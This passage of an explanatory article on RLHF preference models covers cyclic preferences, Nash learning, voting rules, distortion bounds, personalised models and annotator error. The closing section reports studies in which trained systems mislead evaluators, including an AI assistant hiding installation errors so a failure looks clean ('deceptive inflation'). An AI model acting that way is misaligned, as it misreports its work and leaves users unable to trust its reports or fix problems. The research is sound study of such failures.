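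The two numbers can represent the cycle if they are treated as coordinates, with A, B and C placed at equal distances around a circle. The formula then depends on the angle from one response to the other, and each step from A to B, B to C and C to A is a third of a turn. With a radius of 0.89, all three log-odds are 0.69, so each response beats the next two thirds of the time. Larger sets of responses may need more dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that enough dimensions can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. They also let the prompt determine how much each pair of dimensions counts. The mathematics is older than language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of standard economic utility theory that allows for cycles.

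Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four artificial datasets whose preferences ran in circles, such as preferring honesty to truthfulness, truthfulness to helpfulness and helpfulness to honesty. It predicted every held-out comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63% right. This confirms that the model can learn cycles when they exist.

On RewardBench, the general model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests pairs separately, so a model can't raise its score by getting a whole cycle right. The improvement probably comes from the extra flexibility of having several numbers per response.

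The results for policies are less encouraging. After three rounds of training, policies trained with the general model beat GPT-4-turbo's answers more often than policies trained with a Bradley-Terry model, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But they also wrote longer responses, and GPT-4-turbo was the judge. After a correction for length, they won less often in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

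### Nash equilibrium as the target of training

Without scores, a policy has no single number to maximise. Munos and colleagues instead treat training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt, where each tries to write the response that people prefer. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The target is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

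$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-response cycle, a policy that always writes A wins only a third of the time against an opponent that always writes C. A policy that always writes B or always writes C can be beaten just as often. If the policy instead writes each response a third of the time, an opponent that always writes A ties with A, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, which averages to a 50% win rate. The same holds for an opponent that always writes B or always writes C, so no opponent can do better than 50%, and the even mixture is the equilibrium.

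The mixture is uneven when some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The equilibrium policy then writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium mixture of responses represents varied preferences better than a score does. When three groups of people are almost equal in size, a tiny change in their shares can change which response scores highest, while the equilibrium mixture changes only slightly. But a user still receives one response, and if the groups are equal and their preferences form a cycle, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative to whichever response the policy picks.

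Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no two responses are tied, the equilibrium policy always writes a single response rather than a mixture whenever a majority prefers that response to each of the others. In one example, the winner beats three other responses with only 51% to 53% of the vote, and the equilibrium policy never writes anything else.

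Munos and colleagues' training method, Nash-MD, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes another.
3. The pairwise model estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's response.
4. Training makes that response more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with the usual KL penalty.

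The blended opponent keeps the policy from cycling through the same responses. A policy that plays only against its latest version might learn to write A, then switch to C because C beats A, then to B, and then back to A. Munos and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses, that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Many earlier methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would take a lot of memory to store for large language models.

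The paper tests the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. Other versions won between 28% and 56%, depending on how much of the starting model was mixed into the opponent they trained against. The paper doesn't present this as evidence that the method is better, because the two approaches relied on different trained preference models.

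### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues give the main theoretical argument that cycles are unavoidable. They prove that, again assuming no ties, a score can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result depends on a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

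The proof assumes that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses, independently of the other annotators. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. Three annotators then produce a cycle among any three responses with probability 1 in 18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, so the probability that none of them has a cycle is less than 0.4%. In a more general version, rankings follow the Plackett-Luce formula, with a weight for each response in place of $e^{r}$. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

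These assumptions make the theorem less damaging to preference models than it sounds. One cycle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy it, and in the simplest version with three annotators, 17 out of 18 groups of three responses have no cycle. Both versions describe a population that fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The probability that a new annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so the logarithms of the weights work perfectly as scores. The cycles come from which annotators happen to be on a small panel. If the weights differ, having more annotators judge the same responses makes cycles rarer.

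Real populations can contain cycles that don't disappear with more annotators, as the example of accuracy, brevity and tone shows. Nobody has a good estimate of how common these cycles are in preferences between AI responses, partly because many datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, and detecting a cycle takes at least three pairs. Rankings also hide cycles. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked responses instead, which rules out a cycle in any one person's answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

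Even when someone has compared all three pairs, a cycle may only be noise. Suppose a person chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts among three responses with scores of 1, 0 and −1. If they judge each pair once, their choices will form a cycle 13% of the time. Researchers need repeated judgements of the same pairs to tell these chance cycles from real ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that real cycles exist but may not matter much for agreement. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, taking three measures at a time and counting a model as better if it won on at least two. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, though it searched many combinations of models and measures. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about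 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. If 6% of real groups of three responses contained pooled cycles, a single score would lose at most about 0.7 points of agreement, which is small compared with the 25 to 35 points by which most preference models fall short of perfect agreement.

Dong and colleagues add that a network that distinguishes more responses will also detect more cycles. If it treats two responses as identical, it must give them the same score, and any cycle that depends on their difference disappears. In tests on three datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a moderately detailed representation often gave a lower prediction error than a very detailed one. The higher error probably comes from fitting more detail with limited data, since a more detailed representation can produce every score that a coarser one can, and its best possible fit is therefore never worse.

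### Cycles in AI judgements

There is more evidence on language models, which supply many of the labels in preference datasets. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o's verdicts formed cycles in 4.7% of testable cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The paper gives no corresponding figure for people. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents and found at least one cycle for 33% to 50% of the documents, depending on the judge. The cycles occurred mostly among summaries of similar quality. If the same is true of people, cycles could matter more late in a policy's training, when most of its responses are similarly good.

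One explanation for circular preferences is that language models have a consistent ranking but apply it with some randomness. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open models. They asked each model to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They repeated each comparison with four wordings and in both orders.

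Their test uses a rule that any single set of scores with independent noise must follow. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance could explain in nearly every case, and the violations remained within a single wording and order. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

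Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several consistent rankings, so its choices resemble those of a group of people with different views. Mixtures of rankings, with up to about five for some models, often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Human choices in the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture of about 2.6 rankings.

This can't explain all of the violations. Google's Gemma 3 12B broke the rule too, but the analysis found only one ranking for it in three of the four tasks. It also found several rankings for some models when the task was to compare city populations, where only one order is correct, so those rankings must reflect mistakes rather than different values.

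A developer who labels data with such a model may therefore get, from a single AI judge, the kind of cycles that pooling preferences can produce, and asking the judge the same question again won't remove them. Asking it to reason first may not help either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that written reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but also more intransitive.

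### What a score gains by pooling

Giving up the score has a drawback, which *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates with a simple example. Suppose there are $K$ responses to one prompt, $n$ annotators judge each pair, and the true preferences do follow a score. One method estimates each pair's probability using only that pair's $n$ judgements. The other estimates each response's score from all $K-1$ comparisons that include it, then calculates the probabilities from the scores.

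The second method is more accurate because each comparison also provides information about other pairs. If A usually beats C and B usually loses to C, then A will probably beat B, even if few people have compared them directly. A model that allows for cycles can't rely on this inference.

Formenti and colleagues calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest error in any pair's probability. The bound is larger for the method without scores, by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of responses. With 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, the bound for 10 responses is 19 percentage points without scores and 10 with them. For 100 responses, it is 25 without scores and 4 with them. A policy that searches for overrated responses has more to exploit when the errors are larger.

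These figures are upper limits, so the actual errors could differ by less, and the researchers call the argument heuristic. The argument also assumes that a model without scores learns nothing about one pair from another. But real pairwise networks use the same parameters for every pair, and the general preference model gives each response one vector for all its comparisons, so both can apply some of what they learn from one pair to others.

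When there is a real cycle, estimating each pair separately can be more accurate than using a single score. In the two-thirds cycle, a single score predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 17 percentage points however much data it has. An estimate based only on one pair's judgements has a typical error of less than 17 points once more than eight people have judged that pair. Most preference datasets have far fewer judgements per pair, so a single score may be the better estimate even when a cycle exists.

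Formenti and colleagues still use general preference models and propose a way to find the comparisons for which more labels would be most useful. They train an ensemble of five and set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, between two language models. The Leader writes a response, then the Follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. The Leader learns to write responses that make it hard for the Follower to cause disagreement. Developers can then send the comparisons with the most disagreement to annotators.

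The experiments used an AI judge in place of people. The ensemble's average verdict matched the judge's on 92% of comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement, but on 59% in the tenth with the most. Training the two players increased the share of generated comparisons with both a wrong verdict and disagreement above a threshold from 4.4% to 9.6%.

The benefit for annotation is less clear, because training also pushed many more comparisons above the threshold. About 30% of the comparisons above the threshold had the wrong verdict after training, compared with roughly 44% before, so an annotator who checked only these would find fewer errors per label. The researchers have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors they found makes the models harder to exploit.

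## The case against a single model: people who disagree

Annotators can disagree without their pooled preferences forming a cycle, and a single preference model must still turn their choices into one score per response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how training settles such disagreements. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's training data "hidden context". The annotator's identity and instructions are usually hidden context.

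The paper's opening example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A preference model trained on users' choices learns to favour those answers. This makes the chatbot slightly better for the majority, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

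### How training counts votes

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average win rate against the other responses. This average is called the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by it. In this example, the loss is lowest when B scores 0.31 above A and A scores 1.24 above C. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

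Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that minimising the loss ranks responses by their actual average win rate. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The ranking follows because a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

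The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. As with cycles, the order depends on which pairs the developer collects. If annotators compare responses drawn at random, B scores above A only when C makes up more than a fifth of those responses. A language model that writes many near-copies of C can therefore change whether A or B comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it needs a good measure of how similar two responses are.

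Other voting rules have problems too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites a theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule always follows unanimous preferences, and its order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, it must copy one person's ranking.

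B is also a defensible winner, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, although critics say this rewards blandness. A better complaint is that developers make this choice without noticing. If several annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, a common way to clean data, A wins both of its contests and comes first.

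The rule also rewards annotators who misstate their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claim to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Training a policy directly on the comparisons has the same problems. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

Many developers would rather maximise the average benefit to users, but choices between responses don't show how much more one response is worth than another. In Casper and colleagues' example, a poor student's large benefit from the Pell Grant counts for no more than a rich student's slight inconvenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

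The researchers also note that disagreement is harmless when people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. In that case, training normally ranks responses by their average benefit. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. They also warn that counting strong feelings in full gives the most power to people with the most extreme preferences.

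### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates how much a response's value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

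where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If A's is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed values, much like the rating distributions described earlier. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this spread should remain however much data the developer collects.

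The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons. In about half of these, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the rest, the more harmless one. Mixing the two halves turns the instruction behind each choice into hidden context. The researchers then gave the trained models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer). The "cautious" models in the table score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution of predicted scores instead of the mean.

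| Preference model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

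The cautious model with a full distribution preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model, but its agreement on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The improvement came from the caution, since both distributional models did worse than the standard model when they used the mean. The test measured only how the preference models ranked prepared answers, so it is indirect evidence about a chatbot trained against them.

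The method detected the mixture without being given any information about it. The researchers calculated the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the version that models a mean and spread, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the version that models the full distribution, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two versions' results for the same data differ so much that a single figure means little, but both versions gave a lower share on the combined data than on either dataset alone.

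A developer who knows which instructions each annotator followed can more simply train separate models, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. Distributional learning is more useful when nobody recorded the context. But a system that uses it to be cautious can penalise any response that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

### Unanimous preferences and limited models

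In the example with three responses, everyone prefers B to C, and B scores higher. If a model can give each response any score, then of two responses, the one everyone prefers always scores higher. Everyone who prefers C to some other response also prefers B to it, so B's average win rate must be higher.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the model is limited. They assume that each response is represented by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and that the model's score is a weighted sum of them, as in a preference model where training changes only the final layer. They assume annotators also rank responses by a weighted sum of these features, each with their own weights. For the standard loss and a broad class of others, they construct a case in which every annotator prefers one response to another,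 but the model scores the second higher.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with a small example that needs only one annotator. In a version with numbers, the features are accuracy and tone, and the annotator gives them weights of 0.5 and 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Annotator's value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
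| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on accuracy means a smaller weight on tone. The loss is lowest with weights of about 1.00 for accuracy and 0.06 for tone, because both comparisons that include A involve a large difference in accuracy, and a high weight on accuracy lets the model predict them correctly with high confidence. With these weights, the model ranks B above C, although the only annotator prefers C.

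Disagreement between annotators can be enough on its own to keep a preference model's weights small. If some annotators prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a wide gap between the two scores incurs a heavy loss on one group's choices. With its weights limited in this way, the model gives priority to the comparisons that affect the loss most.

Hollender and Kraiczy then proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible models, even when there are only two features and three annotators. Their proofs cover scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and scores from neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and bounded weights. Their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, and the one for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112. So no fixed model size avoids the problem for every set of responses, but a large enough model could still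 avoid it for any particular set. The proofs don't cover models that adjust their features during training, as most preference models do.

Changing the data can also help. A comparison's influence on a linear model depends on the size and direction of the difference between the two responses' features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects every unanimous preference if these differences are all the same size and cover all directions evenly. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size. They could move closer to even coverage by choosing or reweighting comparisons, though the proof applies only to an idealised dataset with perfectly even coverage.

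Even then, the model can violate a majority's preferences. Ge and colleagues require the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent one. In the 60/40 example, that ranking is A, B, C, but standard training puts B first. A larger model wouldn't help, because the scores there were already unrestricted and the failure comes from the way the loss combines votes.

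Ge and colleagues offer a different rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the responses in order of how many other responses they beat in a majority vote, and takes the first one that a linear score could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This works only if some linear score can respect all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every annotator's own ranking fits a linear score.

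In October 2026, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped that assumption. Three responses with a single feature, worth 0, 1 and 2, show why it matters. A linear score can put them in only two of the six possible orders. The researchers therefore add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

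Here $x_c$ is the list of features, $\theta$ the weights and $\varepsilon_c$ the slack. An optimisation program finds the smallest total slack needed to satisfy every unanimous preference and the majority preferences. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the program drops enough of those preferences to break the cycles. Slack always makes it possible to meet these requirements, whatever the annotators prefer and however the developer collected the comparisons.

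Slack belongs to individual responses, so it can't help score a new one. For actual use, the researchers train the weights without slack to get as many of the required preferences right as possible. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers did not test whether this modest gain improves a policy.

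### What the comparisons cannot reveal

A larger model can't recover information that annotators never gave. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value users can lose as a result. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on those values. The formula multiplies the difference in value by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes choices more consistent. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks the better response 73% of the time if it is worth 0.2 more, and 99% of the time if it is worth 1 more.

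A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the best achievable average value.

An example with 100 responses and $\beta = 5$ shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Just under 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and each of the other responses at 0.1. The first group nearly always votes for A, while the second votes against it only 62% of the time, so A ties with every other response at 50%. The other responses also tie with one another. The data would therefore look the same whichever response were A, so no method can identify it, and picking at random finds it only 1% of the time. A has an average value of 0.2 and the others 0.08, so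 a policy that picks one of the others gives users about 40% of the value A would give.

The table gives the bounds for large $\beta$, leaving out smaller terms. Every bound assumes one comparison per user. Nash learning, from the previous section, trains a policy towards an equilibrium of pairwise contests.

| Method | Free policy | Policy kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Every method | At least $\beta/2$ | At least $\beta/2$ |
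| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Standard training | Between $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Grows at least exponentially with $\beta$ |

Counterintuitively, distortion grows as people choose more consistently, because inconsistent choices carry information about how strong their preferences are. People who barely prefer one response to the other pick almost at random, so a lopsided vote suggests strong preferences. If everyone always picked the response they liked even slightly better, the votes would not show how strong those preferences were.

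Standard training does much worse when developers use a KL limit to keep the policy near its starting point, as they normally do. If they also select the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, standard training's distortion may have no upper limit. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much value is lost with real users, and Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean it does better with a typical population.

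Comparisons also don't show what kinds of annotators there are. An even split between two responses could mean that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity between lasting differences in preference and forced choices.

Richer answers can reveal differences in preferences that anonymous pairwise comparisons miss. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish the populations. But if annotators pick the best of the three, those in the first population never choose B, while those in the second choose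 it a third of the time.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that if people's values for different responses follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices can't reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another. The paper uses best-of-three choices to recover this. Distributional preference learning treats the values of the two responses in a pair as independent, which may be wrong.

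It is less settled how much more developers need to ask. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify types of annotator. Halpern and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, in which two comparisons from the same person are enough under mild conditions if each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. Developers need to link several choices to one person. For example, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the population with two opposite rankings, but only a third of those who prefer A to B do in the population with six.

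Some developers have already collected this information and thrown it away, as OpenAI did when it split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs.

### Personal models and explicit rules

The most direct remedy is to give different people different preference models. A developer can group annotators by their choices and train one model per group. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm can alternate between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and retraining the models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of this approach that train a separate policy for each type of user.

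Personal models go further, but nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a large network alone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called LoRe that shares most of the work. It learns a small number $K$ of basic scoring functions $V_k$ from everyone's choices, and each person $i$ gets a personal mixture of them:

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} V_k(y)$$

One basic function might reward brevity and another caution, though training doesn't label them that way. For a new person, the developer only has to estimate $K$ weights, which takes very few comparisons.

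The usual test is PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries that records who made each choice. The table shows how often different models predicted the choices correctly.

| Source | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *PEBS* (2026) | One pooled model, tested on new people | 64.0% |
| *P-GenRM* (2026) | Personalised generative model | 65.3% |
| *EXACT* (2026) | Separate adapter for each person, three base models | 49.6% to 58.9% |

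The three papers split the data differently, and *EXACT* tested only ten people, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, there is no sign of a large gain from personalisation in these results. *P-GenRM* was almost as accurate, at 65.2%, when every group of users counted equally, so it didn't serve large groups at the expense of small ones.

The poor results for separate adapters probably reflect a lack of data. PRISM has about 20 comparisons per person. Someone who picks the shorter response in 13 of 20 comparisons seems to like brevity, but a person with no preference would have a 13% chance of picking it at least that often. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a second dataset with about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 people, but it limits training to at most 150 per person because real users supply so little data.

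*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the broadest case for personal models. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want caveats, a pooled model favours directness and serves the minority badly. Personal models could help the minority without making answers worse for anyone else. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP tests personalised language tasks, not preference models.

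She also acknowledges that a personalised model may show people only what they already agree with, keep their values from changing or learn to manipulate them. To limit these risks, she proposes allowing personal variation only within safety rules that apply to everyone. Someone still has to choose those rules, so personal models reduce the need to combine conflicting preferences but don't remove it.

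For such shared decisions, developers can openly choose a voting rule instead of accepting the one implied by the loss. They could use Ge and colleagues' rule, Nash learning, or a majority vote on each pair. Halpern and colleagues describe how to preserve the disagreement by training a small set of preference models whose combined votes match the observed shares. In the 60/40 example, three models could rank the responses A, B, C and two could rank them B, C, A. A chatbot might then show several answers, or pick one of the five models at random each time. But matching the shares doesn't prove that the models correspond to real groups, since very different populations can produce the same shares.

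Explicit rules also have drawbacks. Some need several people's judgements of the same responses, which most datasets lack. Arrow's theorem also means a developer must decide which flaw to accept. The evidence for these rules is still mostly mathematical.

### Correctness and style

A practical reply is that developers mostly ask annotators about things people largely agree on. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that RLHF has drifted from its original aim of aligning models with human preferences towards making them effective. Developers can build some comparisons without asking anyone's opinion. In mathematics, they pair a correct solution with a wrong one. To teach a model to follow instructions, they generate one response to a prompt that includes a requirement such as "use only lowercase letters" and another to the prompt without it, then use a program to check which response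 complies. Lambert says that in such narrow areas, these pairs can work better than judgements of quality.

Most of the objections in this section do not apply to this kind of data. If everyone would give the same answer after checking it, there are no competing groups to balance, and the Borda count ranks the correct solution first. Halpern and colleagues also accept that pooled models have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

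The reply is weaker when people disagree about style. Lambert's own example of a task with no right answer is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and he leaves open whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal. Gârbacea points out that some users want a concise definition and others want a detailed explanation with examples, and neither group is mistaken. A single model that settles on one style may only mildly annoy the people who wanted the other. The choice matters more when people disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse, or when a minority needs information that most users would rather skip.

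## The case against human choices as a measure of value

Personal preference models and explicit voting rules still treat each choice as a reliable record of what one person wants. The broadest objection to preference models is that people's choices are often a poor guide to what they value. If so, a model could correctly predict every annotator's choice in every comparison and still produce a policy trained to do the wrong things.

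The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each is open to a different objection.

| | Claim | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | A preference model learns what people choose in a labelling interface. | It starts from a language model, which already contains a lot of information about human values. |
| Premise 2 | These choices differ from what people value in systematic ways. | Annotators usually answer a narrow question, such as which response follows the instructions better, and people are often good at that. |
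| Premise 3 | More choices of the same kind repeat the same errors. | Annotators have different biases, which partly cancel out. |
| Conclusion | No loss function or ensemble can correct the errors from these choices alone. | Reasonable assumptions about how people make mistakes can correct some of them. |

The objection to the first premise has some force. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that language models learn roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean from ordinary text. But Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the starting model also brings biases. The training loss also depends only on agreement with annotators, so where their choices conflict with the model's prior knowledge, enough comparisons will move the model towards those choices.

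### How choices go wrong

Annotators have limited time, and they can notice length, formatting and a confident tone at a glance, while a factual error may take ten minutes to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long.

More time doesn't always help people find errors. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They also warn that different annotators can make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes weaken the objection to the third premise. If some annotators favour long answers and others favour short ones, their biases cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that nearly everyone shares remains.

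Preferring long answers isn't always a mistake, since some people want more detail. Developers can subtract the effect of length from the scores, as the Qwen team did with its forum votes, but they can't tell from the choices alone whether they should.

People's preferences also shift. In a post on his blog, Interconnects, Lambert lists three effects from research on recommender systems: people come to like what they see often, repeat whatever has brought them rewards, and return to their usual level of happiness after a change. He concludes that even a well-instructed annotator will drift over time. Lambert and colleagues add that the visual layout of the options influences choices, and that labelling many examples in a row may change an annotator's preferences, although training treats every label as independent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention framing, where the wording of a question changes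 the answer, and anchoring, where an initial figure or example pulls later judgements towards it. This evidence comes from other tasks, so the size of these effects in AI labelling is uncertain.

### When annotators cannot see everything

Casper and colleagues describe how researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in a flat image this looked the same as reaching for it.

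Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 to the user if the log shows the error, and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the user can't fix a problem they don't know about. Leaving the system untouched is worth 0. A user who sees a log without errors believes there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the clean log seems to be worth −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this user will prefer the clean log to the visible error 97% of the time, even when the assistant has hidden a failure. Collecting more of these comparisons reduces the preference model's uncertainty, but the model still ranks the hidden failure above the visible one.

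Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that people choose according to what they believe happened. They prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator. If that policy isn't actually the best, it must make its results look better than they are, which they call deceptive inflation, or give up real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification, or both. An assistant that fills the log with unnecessary detail to prove it is working would be an example of overjustification.

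The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but real users rarely know this much. A user who knew that this assistant always hid its failures would correctly value the clean log at −5.

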